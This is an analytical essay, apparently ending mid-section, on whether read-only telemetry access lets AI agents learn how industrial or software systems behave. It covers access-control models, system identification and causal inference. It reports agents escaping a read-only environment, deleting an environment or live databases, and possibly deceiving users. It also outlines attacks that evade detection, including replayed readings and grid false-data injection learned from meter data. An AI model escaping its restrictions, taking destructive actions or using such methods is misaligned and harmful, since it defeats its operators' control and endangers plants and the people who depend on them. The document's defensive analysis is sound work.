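# Read-only access as a hazard when AI agents can learn how a system behaves from its telemetry

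## What read-only access allows and why permissions focus on writing

Read-only access is permission to retrieve data from a system but not to change the system. Companies often give it to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that can call outside tools to look things up, analyse them or act. An agent with read-only access can help find out why a machine or an online service has failed, or predict which part will need maintenance next, and its owner need not worry that it will switch something off. It mostly reads telemetry, which is the measurements, logs and status records that a system sends out about its operation.

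Permissions usually focus on writing because reading doesn't change the system being observed. But an agent that reads telemetry can learn how the system behaves under strain, where its limits are and which parts depend on which, and it keeps that knowledge afterward. If it knows the system well enough to explain why it failed, it may also know something about how to make it fail.

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, uses such an agent to investigate faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from one of the service's AI models were stalling halfway. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session. The agent searched the logs through accounts with ReadOnly permissions, ruled out the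 competing explanations and posted a diagnosis that linked each claim to the query behind it. All this took 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and typed a one-sentence instruction.

People who run factories, power stations and waterworks have the same reasons to want such help. Their agents would read from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. OT produces process values, which are measurements such as temperature, pressure, flow or voltage. These change constantly, and a pressure reading may be out of date within a minute. OT owners also keep engineering configuration data, the long-lived records of how a plant is built and controlled. These include network drawings and logic diagrams, and a logic diagram can stay correct for decades.

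### Least privilege, secrecy and integrity

The principle of least privilege is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting stored information in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wrote that its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to check after a misuse.

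Saltzer and Schroeder meant least privilege to cover reading as well as writing. Their example of it is the military rule of "need-to-know", which is only about reading. They also describe an airline whose reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. The airline may still refuse to let him print the whole passenger list, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. For an AI agent, the equivalent limit is its read scope, which covers what data it may read, at what detail, for how long and for what task.

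One passage in Saltzer and Schroeder describes a problem similar to the one with telemetry. A computer might show a user statistics about a set of records but no single record, and they asked what the user could work out by statistical tests without ever having access to the data itself. They left that question to other researchers and concentrated on direct access, though they conceded that they saw no conceptual reason to treat the two differently.

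They also sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. Engineers now usually call the corresponding goals secrecy (or confidentiality), integrity and availability. Two models from the 1970s, both developed in work for the US Air Force, treat reading differently because each is meant to protect a different one of these goals.

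The first comes from Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) and concerns secrecy. The second comes from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977), which restated the secrecy rules as short axioms and then proposed three policies for keeping information valid. According to Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*, only one of these, strict integrity, had much lasting influence, and it is the one people mean by "the Biba model". It is the dual of Bell–LaPadula. Both models give a level to every subject (a user or program) and every object (a file or data store), but in Biba's the levels stand for trustworthiness instead of secrecy, and the inequalities in the rules are reversed.

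| Model | What it protects | A subject may observe an object only if | A subject may modify an object only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | Secrecy | level(object) ≤ level(subject) | level(subject) ≤ level(object) |
| Biba, strict integrity | Integrity | level(subject) ≤ level(object) | level(object) ≤ level(subject) |

The secrecy rules let information move only upward, so a program with a high clearance cannot pass secrets down to one with a low clearance. On their own, the two rules stop a program with no clearance from reading a secret file but let it overwrite that file, so a plant owner could not rely on them to protect a boiler's settings from being changed.

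A cautious owner who follows Biba's rules might give a monitoring agent the lowest integrity level in the plant. The agent could then read every object there but modify nothing above its own level. This read-only access raises no integrity concerns. Biba's rules restrict reading only to protect trusted programs from data of doubtful origin.

Bell–LaPadula would restrict the agent's reading if someone had given the telemetry a high secrecy level. But each object has its own level, so a thousand sensor readings marked low stay low under the rules, no matter what a reader could infer from all of them together.

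Owners of OT have good reasons to put integrity and availability first. Office networks tend to put secrecy first, and a bank would rather take its website down for an hour than expose its customers' accounts. In a plant, an unresponsive controller or an altered valve command can wreck equipment, cut off a town's water or injure people, and backups can't undo physical damage. An outsider learns very little from a single leaked temperature. Operators also need to see what the plant is doing at every moment, above all in an emergency, so a security measure that delays or blocks a reading can itself be dangerous. Owners therefore usually restrict write access tightly and share readings freely. This reasoning works for individual process values but much less well for engineering configuration data, and government agencies have begun to warn owners about exposing OT data.

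### Why reads look like the safe half

The best argument for focusing permissions on writing is that a mistaken deletion may be permanent, while a mistaken query leaves nothing to repair. Worry about agents also usually centers on what they can change, as in a dispute recounted by TechTarget. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, from anonymous sources, that Amazon's own AI tools had triggered at least two outages, and that a Kiro coding agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed this. It acknowledged one outage, of a cost-reporting service in one region, and attributed it to "misconfigured access controls". In both accounts, the problem came from what somebody's permissions allowed them to change.

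Reads also make up most of the work in diagnosis. In the Kiro team's system, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, which Somarouthu calls "safe, reversible, parallelizable", meaning in the last case that many can run at once. The team can require approval for the few remaining calls, but requiring it for every read would remove the speed that makes the agent useful. The percentage is the team's own figure for a single system, and it counts calls without measuring how sensitive the data were.

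The figures for agent tools in general are quite different. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers created these tools between November 2024 and February 2026. Perception tools, which read data and include monitoring and diagnostics, made up 50.6% of the tools but only 31.7% of downloads. Action tools, which change something, made up 36.0% of the tools and 64.8% of downloads, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months.

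This does not contradict the Kiro figure, because downloads count installations, not calls. A developer may install one log reader and one file editor, and the agent may then call the log reader a thousand times. Stein had download data for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that host the tools, and credited each download to every tool on the server. The study also provides little evidence about factories, because industrial tasks share a remainder category with healthcare, logistics and several others, and that whole category holds only 5% of the tools.

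Like the Kiro team, Stein bases the distinction in risk on whether an agent can act or only observe. The move from perception to action comes first in the study's list of changes that amplify the risks of agents, and an agent with only sensor-type tools has limited "direct impact". Production agents have deleted live databases, and Stein attributes such incidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions. The argument probably holds without qualification for much everyday telemetry. Its weak point is the word "reversible", because even if the system can be returned to its earlier state, nobody can withdraw what an agent, or a thief with a copy of its data, has already learned.

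### From observing to an effect

Reading leads to damage only if three things happen in order. First, someone or something observes the system. Second, the observer uses those observations to form a system model, a description that predicts how the system responds to its inputs and disturbances. Third, an action reaches the system and does more harm than it would have without the model.

Observation is less passive than the phrase "read-only" suggests. In the MITRE report, Biba defined it as a test of information that leads the observing subject into one of several distinct states. The observer changes even though the object does not. An agent changes in this way when it reads a log and uses it to decide which log to read next.

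Another of the Kiro team's investigations illustrates the second step. An alarm on a newly added AI model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated groups of servers, while the rest had none. It suspected that the groups had unequal quotas and checked this with ReadOnly credentials, which exposed a hidden bug in another system the service relied on. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

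This was useful work, and it was also the discovery of a weak point by reading alone. Telemetry does not reveal everything, though. The Kiro agent had far more than measurements, including 107 written playbooks and an archive of hundreds of past investigations. Watching a system that runs steadily also reveals little about how it would respond to a shock. And a fault-finder may need a much cruder model of the system than an attacker does. To find a fault, it is often enough to know that a bearing is running hotter than usual, without knowing what would make it seize.

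Read-only access is meant to block the third step, and it does close the most direct route. But a person may still act on the agent's advice, another program may have the write permission that the agent lacks, or an intruder may have gained control of equipment by some separate means. None of them strictly needs a system model to do damage. *Access Control*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on secrecy and integrity, points out that a subject cannot leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad data without reading any. Someone can also interfere with a plant without knowing how it behaves. The hazard of reading is therefore how much more harm an action can do, or how much longer it can go unnoticed, because someone first learned how the system behaves. Limiting what an agent may read helps little where uninformed interference would do just as much harm.

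Reading and acting are also becoming less separate. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on an interview with the president of NeuBird AI, whose agents look for the causes of software failures. The president said the company's new product can also identify a security patch, help build it and roll it out, subject to the customer's approvals. By the vendor's account, then, a customer who buys the product has one agent that both investigates failures and installs patches. Owners also cannot always rely on an environment being read-only just because it is labeled that way. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside website from an environment that should have allowed only reading, according to researchers cited in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

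This hazard differs from an ordinary data leak. When a log contains a password, or a hospital exposes its patients' records, the record itself is secret and disclosing it does the harm. The owner can find such records and encrypt or remove them. Telemetry may contain no secret record. The agent has permission to read each item, each item may be dull, and the data doesn't have to leave the owner's systems. The sensitive thing is the system model, which may not exist anywhere until a reader puts it together. Unlike a patient's diagnosis, it loses its value if the owner changes how the system works.

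### An intruder, a bad agent and an honest mistake

Stein divides the risks of AI agents into misuse, misalignment and mistakes, along with wider structural effects, and the risks of read-only access fall into much the same categories.

An intruder may take over the agent's data. This risk doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, only on its holding a lot of data in one place. Someone who broke into a system like the Kiro team's could reach logs from many accounts and an archive of past investigations that already contains much of the work of modelling. The intruder would still have to find a way to act. Limiting what the agent can read helps directly, because an intruder can't steal data the agent never had. Controlling what happens to data after release is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and found in 1975 that the few existing mechanisms were incomplete.

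The agent itself may also pursue something its users did not intend. With telemetry, this risk depends on more assumptions than the intruder case, because the agent must have a harmful aim, a good enough model of the system and a way around its own permissions. Stein observes that misaligned agents with only reasoning tools can deceive users but cannot act themselves. An agent that can only read is in nearly the same position, so it is most likely to have an effect through a person who trusts it.

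An honest agent's mistakes can also take effect through that person. The engineer on call for Kiro reads a finished brief and gives a one-sentence decision, which works well as long as the brief is right. The team stores each human correction as a lesson and feeds it to every later session. Somarouthu admits that the software for capturing lessons once failed by accepting whatever text was pending. A false lesson stored that way could mislead every session that reads it. Biba's rule against reading less trustworthy data addresses this problem. In a control room, the same kind of error could lead an operator to shut down a healthy pump or keep a failing one running.

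Narrowing read access leaves an intruder with less to steal and a badly behaved agent with less to learn from. But it may increase the risk from an honest agent, because a diagnosis based on partial data is more likely to be wrong, and the operator who acts on it may have no way to tell.

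## What theory says can be learned by watching a system

Telemetry helps an attacker, or an agent looking for a fault, only as far as it reveals how the system responds. For at least half a century, control engineers have studied how to build models of systems from recorded inputs and outputs, because it is hard to design a good controller without a model. They call this system identification, and their theorems show when a record can or cannot determine the model and roughly how long the record has to be.

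### Fitting a model to a record

Inputs are the quantities that drive a system from outside, such as the power going to a heater. Outputs are what the sensors measure. The state is a set of numbers that sums up the system's past and, together with future inputs, determines what happens next. A boiler's state might include the temperature of its metal, which no sensor measures. In a small heated room, the air temperature can serve as the state, and a thermometer measures it directly.

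The simplest useful model has one input and one state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Here x is the room's temperature in degrees above or below the thermostat's setpoint, and u is the heater's power above or below the level that keeps the room at the setpoint. The number a is the share of any departure from the setpoint that remains at the next reading if u is zero. The number b is how many degrees one extra unit of power adds. Noise stands for draughts, visitors and everything else the model leaves out.

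To find a and b, an engineer usually starts with least squares. For any guess at the two numbers, the model predicts each reading from the one before, and the prediction error is x(t+1) − a·x(t) − b·u(t). Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Calculus turns that into two equations, in which Σ means a sum over the record and x⁺ is the next reading after x:

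a·Σx² + b·Σxu = Σx·x⁺

a·Σxu + b·Σu² = Σu·x⁺

Any laptop can solve these equations. The same method works for larger systems, where matrices A and B replace a and b. But the equations have a single solution only if x and u varied separately during the recorded period.

### Excitation

If the heater's power never changed, nobody could calculate the heater's effect from the log. A record must include enough variation in a system's inputs to show how the system responds. Engineers call this variation excitation.

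*A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) defines the idea exactly. An input is "persistently exciting of order L" if no fixed weighted sum of L consecutive values, with weights not all zero, equals zero throughout the record. A constant input has order 1 but not order 2, because each value minus the next is always zero. A pure sine wave reaches order 2 and no higher. A long enough random input reaches any order.

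Their theorem applies to noise-free linear systems that are controllable, which roughly means that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. If such a system has n state variables and its input is persistently exciting of order L + n, then every response of length L that it could produce is a weighted sum of stretches of that length already in the record. If L also exceeds the system's lag, the longest delay that its equations need, the record "completely specifies the laws of the system".

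The record can be short. For a system with m inputs, n states and a lag of ℓ, Willems and colleagues put the minimum number of readings at (ℓ + n + 1)·m + ℓ + n when the input is random. That is 5 readings for the heated room and 81 for a system with twenty states, one input and one output. At one reading a minute, 81 readings take less than an hour and a half.

Real plants are noisy and only roughly linear, so nobody should expect to learn one in 81 minutes. Persistent excitation is also a sufficient condition that has not been shown to be necessary. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of methods that design controllers from data, notes that the lemma has prompted researchers to ask whether designing a controller requires persistent excitation. The poor excitation of a record is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could learn anything useful from it.

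The engineers in these papers also have the advantage of choosing the system's inputs. According to *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (2024), the data identify a linear system uniquely if the inputs are "chosen to be sufficiently persistently exciting". An agent with read-only access is limited to passive observation, which means collecting data without choosing or influencing the inputs.

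### How a thermostat hides the room

In most plants, a controller sets the inputs in response to the measured outputs, an arrangement called a closed loop. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists production plants, transport, heating and water supply as places where operators depend on feedback and turning it off would be very expensive. Such places usually collect data around the clock to monitor safety and performance. The course text adds that engineers do not always use this data for identification, because the closed loop makes that harder.

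The heated room shows why. Let a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and let the thermostat apply u = −0.4x, so that it adds 0.4 units of heat for every degree the room is too cold. Leaving out the noise and substituting gives

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) − 0.5 × 0.4·x(t) = 0.7·x(t)

A watcher with a perfect record sees each departure from the setpoint shrink to 0.7 of its size by the next reading. But any room in which a − 0.4b = 0.7 would behave identically, such as one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. In the least-squares equations, substituting u = −0.4x makes the second equation −0.4 times the first, which leaves one equation for two unknowns. A longer record doesn't help, and neither do draughts, because the thermostat responds to every disturbance by the same rule.

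If somebody disconnected the thermostat and held the heater one unit above its usual level, the real room would settle 5 degrees above the setpoint (0.5 ÷ 0.1), but the room with a = 0.8 would settle only 1.25 degrees above it (0.25 ÷ 0.2). A watcher who had picked the wrong room could therefore predict the temperature perfectly under the thermostat and still misjudge by a factor of four how far the heater would warm the room.

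The algebra comes from *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976), a survey that *Automatica* published the following year. The survey points out that knowing the controller's setting does not help. In the room example, the watcher can read that setting, 0.4, directly from the log anyway.

A careless watcher who simply correlates temperature with power can be misled even more. In the log the heater runs hard when the room is cold, so the watcher would find x = −2.5u, as if heat cooled the room. Gustavsson and colleagues also describe this error, noting that a method may return the controller's rule inverted if it does not require causes to come before effects. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) traces the problem to feedback, which makes a plant's input depend on the disturbances to its output. An open window cools the room and raises the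 heater's power at once, and a method that assumes the heater's power is unrelated to the disturbance will attribute some of the window's effect to the heater.

Prediction-error methods fit a model of the system and usually one of the noise. They can give correct answers from closed-loop data if the record contains enough excitation and the model is flexible enough. Forssell and Ljung showed in *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) that most of the common approaches amount to prediction-error methods that describe the system and its noise in different ways.

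How accurately a system can be learned from measurements depends heavily on the method used. Students at Linköping University analyse 10,000 measurements from one closed-loop system in three ways. Spectral analysis, which works frequency by frequency, produces a false peak that could mislead an engineer who did not know the true system. A model of the right size that leaves out the structure of the noise is very different from the true system, while a model that includes this structure is very close. The students can check their answers against the true system, but an intruder or an agent reading a plant's logs usually could not.

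### Ordinary changes that do the work of experiments

Now suppose somebody adds 1 to the heater's input from outside the loop, and the log records the total input. The room starts at x = 0, so the thermostat contributes nothing and the input is 1. The next temperature is 0.5, so b must be 0.5. At 0.5 degrees the thermostat subtracts 0.2, so the input is 0.8, and the next temperature is 0.85. Since 0.85 = a × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, a must be 0.9. These two inputs and the temperatures that followed are enough to determine a and b, which would be impossible from a record of the undisturbed room, however long.

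The watcher did nothing except read, and the arithmetic is the same no matter who added the 1 or why. Plant operators routinely make changes of this kind when they move setpoints, retune controllers or take equipment out of service. The table shows several for the same room, again without noise.

| What happens in the room | What appears in the log | What the watcher can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat runs as usual | Departures shrink to 0.7 | Only that a − 0.4b = 0.7 |
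| Someone raises the setpoint by 1 degree | Inputs 0.4 and 0.32, then temperatures 0.2 and 0.34 above the old setpoint | b = 0.5, then a = 0.9 |
| A technician retunes the thermostat to u = −0.6x | Departures now shrink to 0.6 | A second equation, a − 0.6b = 0.6, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9 |
| The thermostat is out for repair and the heater stays at its usual level | Departures shrink to 0.9 | a = 0.9, and from the earlier log b = 0.5 |
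| The thermostat always reacts one reading late | Each temperature is 0.9 times the last minus 0.2 times the one before | a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, with no change of settings |

Gustavsson and colleagues proved the general version for linear systems. If outside signals enter the loop independently, vary richly enough and are as many as the system's inputs, good methods can identify the system whatever the feedback is. These signals may be deliberate tests, noise in the controller or changes of setpoint. Even without them, the system can be identified if it switches between several sufficiently different controllers, and two are enough if it has as many inputs as outputs. The single step in the example is enough for a noise-free room with one state, but a large system would need much more variation.

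*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) reports that in some loops, delays and the controller's own dynamics make the data informative even when the setpoint never moves, as the late thermostat in the last row illustrates. So the simple thermostat that responds instantly and in strict proportion is close to the worst case for a watcher. But when random disturbances are the only source of variation, the watcher may need an extremely long record.

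A closed loop does not guarantee that a watcher's model of the system will be worse than the owner's. *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* (2020) describes a way for a controller and a plant to exchange a secret that an eavesdropper misses, provided the eavesdropper's model of the plant is less accurate than the defender's. The paper assumes this condition holds because the defender can choose inputs that excite the plant's dynamics, while the eavesdropper has only data from normal operation. The paper does not test this assumption, but it is often reasonable, because engineers typically collect data for their models during dedicated tests.

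Gustavsson and colleagues found that feedback does not in itself make estimates less accurate. They compared experiments that let the output vary by the same amount, which is the fair comparison if safety or production requirements limit how far a plant may stray. For the first-order system they analysed, one of the best experiments kept a feedback controller running and added random noise to the input. Another spent half the time on each of two controller settings. Someone who has read ten years of a plant's logs could therefore know at least as much about how it behaves as an owner who has never run a test on it.

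### How much data a watcher needs

A record may contain the right kind of variation and still be too short. The sample complexity is the number of readings needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Older statistical theory dealt mainly with what happens as the record grows without limit. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) cites Lennart Ljung's textbook *System Identification* for this theory. Newer work covers what can be learned from a finite record.

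The encouraging case, for anyone trying to learn, is a directly excited system, in which noise or inputs push on every state. Tsiamis and Pappas draw on earlier work for the case where noise pushes equally on every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, least squares finds the matrix A to within an error of ε once the number of readings N satisfies

N ≥ (c·σ²/s) · (1/ε²) · (n·log(n/δ) + D)

Here c is a constant, σ² is the strength of the noise, n is the number of states, and D grows slowly with the length of the record. The quantity s measures how much excitation reaches the least excited combination of states. Because of the 1/ε² term, ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the data. The number of states matters much less, and the amount of data needed grows only as a polynomial in n.

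A system is harder to learn by watching when excitation has to pass through a chain. For example, in a row of rooms with a heater at the far end, each room might pass on less than half of its own change in temperature. Almost none of the change then reaches the second room from the near end. Because that room's temperature hardly varies, it is hard for the watcher to learn how strongly the room affects its neighbor.

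Tsiamis and Pappas proved that in a class of systems that includes such chains, every identification method needs, in the worst case, at least

N ≥ (4^(n−3) / 3ε²) · log(1/δ)

readings. Each extra state multiplies this bound by four, so ten extra states multiply it by about a million. If one link in the chain can be arbitrarily weak, no finite record is enough. In simulations they placed more inputs along a chain so that none of the states was far from one, and the number of readings needed then grew polynomially instead of exponentially.

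These bounds give a plant owner less protection than they might seem to. They describe the worst system in a class, and many long chains may be easier to learn. They also count the data needed to recover the matrix itself, which Tsiamis and Pappas note is a different standard from accurate prediction. A watcher who cannot estimate a very weak link may not need it, because a disturbance at the far end of the chain has little effect past that link. Tsiamis and Pappas also offer an equivalent reading of their result, in which the learner needs only a reasonable amount of data but must use inputs that grow exponentially stronger with the length of the chain. An intruder who could act only at the far end would have much the same difficulty disturbing the near end.

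In other ways the results overstate what a watcher can learn. Tsiamis and Pappas assume that sensors measure every state, and their guarantees of easy learning rely on the learner applying random inputs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey of the field, likewise calls a class of systems learnable if some algorithm, together with some policy for setting the inputs, succeeds with a finite number of readings. An agent with read-only access has to accept whatever policy the plant already follows.

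Jedra and Proutiere (2019), in *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, study a setting closer to that of an agent that can only watch. Some of their bounds apply to uncontrolled systems, in which no one sets an input and only noise moves the state. They also calculate the minimum amount of data needed to identify a particular system, rather than the worst one in its class. For uncontrolled systems, this minimum depends only on how well noise spreads through the states in a finite time, and ordinary methods come close to it for many systems. Two plants of the same size can need very different amounts of data, so the results give no general figure for how many days of logs are enough to learn how a plant behaves.

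### Why seeing does not settle doing

The heated room is linear and its log lists every input, but a broader result covers systems of almost any form. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a system by a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and from chance factors outside the model. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value. Holding the heater at 1, for instance, replaces the thermostat's rule and leaves the room's other rules unchanged.

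Such a model can be used to answer questions on three levels, which Judea Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers the probabilities in passive records. Doing covers what would happen under an intervention. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different, such as whether a failed pump would have survived with more oil.

An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much observed outcomes can differ from the results of intervening. Among patients who took a drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. Doctors in the example mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, who are all naturally resistant to the disease. This prescribing pattern makes a harmful drug look helpful, just as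 the thermostat's control of the heating can make heat appear to cool the room.

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that, in general, even careful watching is not enough to untangle causes like those in that example. For almost every structural causal model, the answers on one level do not determine the answers on the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, since for every model there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention.

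Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models that fit the same observations but differ about the result of an intervention. In both, treatment and recovery look like independent coin flips. If everyone is treated, half the patients recover in the first model, where treatment has no effect, and three-quarters recover in the second. The rooms with a = 0.9 and a = 0.8 are another such pair. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models like these and measures how far from the observed data someone must move to tell them apart.

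The most important detail for read-only agents may be a footnote in the chapter, which says that no amount of computing or data from the lower level makes up for the missing information. A more capable AI system would therefore have no advantage over a weaker one if both had only the observations. Any advantage would have to come from what it already knows or can look up. How well current systems reason about causes is a separate question that only tests can answer.

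The theorem assumes a finite set of variables and no circular dependence among them. A feedback loop can meet the second condition if each variable is treated as separate at each time step, so that the current temperature sets the heater's current output, which then affects the next temperature. A more serious reservation is that the theorem also assumes an observer who knows nothing about the mechanisms, while most people who look at a plant's telemetry know something about them.

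### What physics and documents add

The watcher who found a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 after somebody added 1 to the input did work out the effect of an action from observations. This does not contradict the theorem, because the watcher had also assumed that heat warms rooms, that the model has the form a·x + b·u, and that nothing unrecorded happened when the input changed. If the person who turned up the heater had also opened a window that lowered the temperature by 0.2 degrees, the first temperature would have been 0.3, and the watcher would have concluded that b was 0.3.

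Many of these assumptions come from known physics. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where science has established the mechanisms, as in Newtonian mechanics, anyone can compute the effect of an intervention directly. A watcher who knows only part of the mechanism may also be able to predict the effect. Much of their chapter is about combining observations with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, and they show that this is sometimes but not always enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A plant's piping and logic diagrams contain much of the same information as a causal graph, though they are not causal graphs in the formal sense.

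Some documents help far more than others. In the room, the thermostat's manual would add nothing, because its setting of 0.4 is already visible in the log. A builder's estimate of how fast the room loses heat would give a, and then a single equation would give b. Gustavsson and colleagues note that their version of the example also becomes identifiable once a is known. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about heat exchangers, a common type of industrial equipment. An open-loop test could identify two of the process's parameters separately, but in a closed loop they become mixed up with the controller. Whether an observer can separate them again depends on what the observer knows about the process and the controller, and on which inputs vary.

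Documents may also reveal the system's order, which is the number of past values its equations need. More data cannot easily replace this knowledge. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, under a fixed linear controller and without noise, a family of wrong models reproduces the record exactly. The watcher therefore cannot test afterward whether its chosen model is right, and must know the order beforehand.

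Process values may therefore reveal much less about a system than engineering configuration data does. A stream of temperatures from a well-regulated plant may fit thousands of models of it, and a single page of design data could rule out nearly all of them.

### Behavior near failure

A watcher with a correct model of normal operation may still know little about how the plant fails, though the theory supports this only indirectly.

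According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on adaptive control, a control system tends to hold a plant at a set point or on a set path, and this motion may not be rich enough to identify the plant. The better the controller works, the fewer readings the log will contain from near the plant's limits.

A linear model fitted close to the setpoint can be badly wrong far from it. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the model predicts that holding the heater 10 units above its usual level would warm the room by 50 degrees. A real heater would reach full power or trip a safety cut-out long before that. A log of half-degree departures from the setpoint doesn't show where the cut-out is or what the room does after it trips.

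Deliberate experiments often leave the same gap. The method in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* adds a probing signal to a running loop but keeps the disturbance to the output within preset limits. Data from such a test can give an accurate model of the system within those limits but contain no readings from outside them.

Some records do cover behaviour outside normal operation. A plant that has tripped, overheated or come close to either will have logged the episode, probably in more detail than usual, and commissioning tests may have pushed equipment toward its rated limits. Alarm lists and protection settings state some of those limits outright, so a reader doesn't have to infer them. For software, the archive of past investigations that the Kiro team's agent consults is a similar record, since every entry begins with something going wrong.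 A month of logs that includes one serious fault could therefore reveal more about how a plant fails than years of logs from steady running.

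## Simulations and test rigs in which an attacker learns from data

Since the late 2000s, security researchers have studied what an attacker could do with a model of a system. They attack mostly simulated power grids, motors and vehicles, and occasionally a laboratory rig, and measure how far they can push the system before an alarm goes off.

### Knowing, reading and disrupting

These studies are hard to compare because researchers give their attackers very different advantages. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes any attacker by three things. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, its controller and its alarm software. Disclosure resources are the sensor readings and control commands the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the attacker's means of affecting the system by blocking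 data, falsifying it or physically interfering with the equipment.

An eavesdropper has only disclosure resources, and Teixeira and colleagues note that these "alone cannot disrupt the system operation". An AI agent with read-only access is similar, but it may also have considerable model knowledge from manuals and drawings.

Researchers staged four attacks on a laboratory rig in which two pumps feed four water tanks under wireless control. Software predicted the sensor readings and raised an alarm if the actual readings differed too much from the prediction.

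| What the attacker did | Model knowledge | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked about 90% of sensor messages | None | None | No significant change in the tanks, no alarm |
| Drained a tank while replaying old readings | The rig's physical layout | One sensor | Tank emptied, no alarm |
| Falsified the pump commands | An exact model | None | Tank emptied before the alarm went off |
| Added a false offset to one command and one reading | A partial model | None | Tank overflowed, no alarm |

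The three attackers with some knowledge of the system emptied or flooded a tank, while the one with none achieved nothing. This fits the idea that knowledge adds to the harm an action can do. But the attackers also had different means of disruption (the one who stole the water, for example, could open a tap), so knowledge may not explain all of the difference.

Two of the successful attackers read no data because they already had a model. The one who replayed old readings didn't need a model of how the water levels respond, because a recording of ordinary telemetry was enough to hide the theft. In this framework, attackers who have a model start with it. Later researchers have tried to find out whether an attacker could learn one by reading data.

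### Power grids, with and without a known model

Grid operators can't measure everything, so every few minutes their software estimates the state of the grid from the available meter readings. It discards any reading that is too inconsistent with the rest.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who controls enough meters can shift the estimate by any amount without triggering this check, because the false readings are consistent with each other and describe a different state of the grid. The attacker knew the grid's model, meaning which lines connect which points and what their electrical properties are. An intruder might steal that information from a control center, but good security would make it difficult.

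*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) describes an attacker who has no model of the power grid. The attacker records meter readings and works out from them the pattern that valid readings follow. In tests on two standard simulated networks, with 14 and 118 connection points, an attacker given 1,000 sets of readings distorted the operator's estimate about as much as one who knew the whole model.

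In the larger network, an attacker who could read only about 2% of the sensors did almost as well. Choosing which sensors to read took some knowledge of the grid's layout and the sensors' locations, but not of the lines' electrical properties. Kim and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled too few meters to evade the check and instead caused the software to discard genuine readings and keep false ones.

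Most earlier defenses were designed for an attacker who already had the grid model, so they focused on authenticating meters to stop anyone from altering their data. Kim and colleagues point out that if the owner keeps the model secret, the attacker must be able to read the meter data as well as alter it. They therefore recommend encryption and access control to limit what an attacker can read, in addition to authentication. This is a direct argument for limiting read access, although hiding the meter readings helps much less if the grid model has already leaked.

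Some features of the simulations made the attack easier. Each set of readings came from an independent random state of the grid, so 1,000 of them covered a lot of variation. Real demand changes slowly over the day, so consecutive readings are similar and a real attacker would probably have to watch for longer. Both networks also had a meter at every point and on every line. On the other hand, the attack used a linear approximation and still worked on a nonlinear simulation of the grid. The researchers measured the error in the operator's estimate and did not show that it would lead to a blackout.

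This attacker learned which combinations of readings are normal, and passive observation is enough for that. It never learned how the grid responds to anything, so the theoretical limits on learning from a closed loop, or on inferring the effects of actions from observation, offer little protection against this kind of attack. Any physical harm would come from operators or control software acting on the false estimate.

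### Learning how a machine responds

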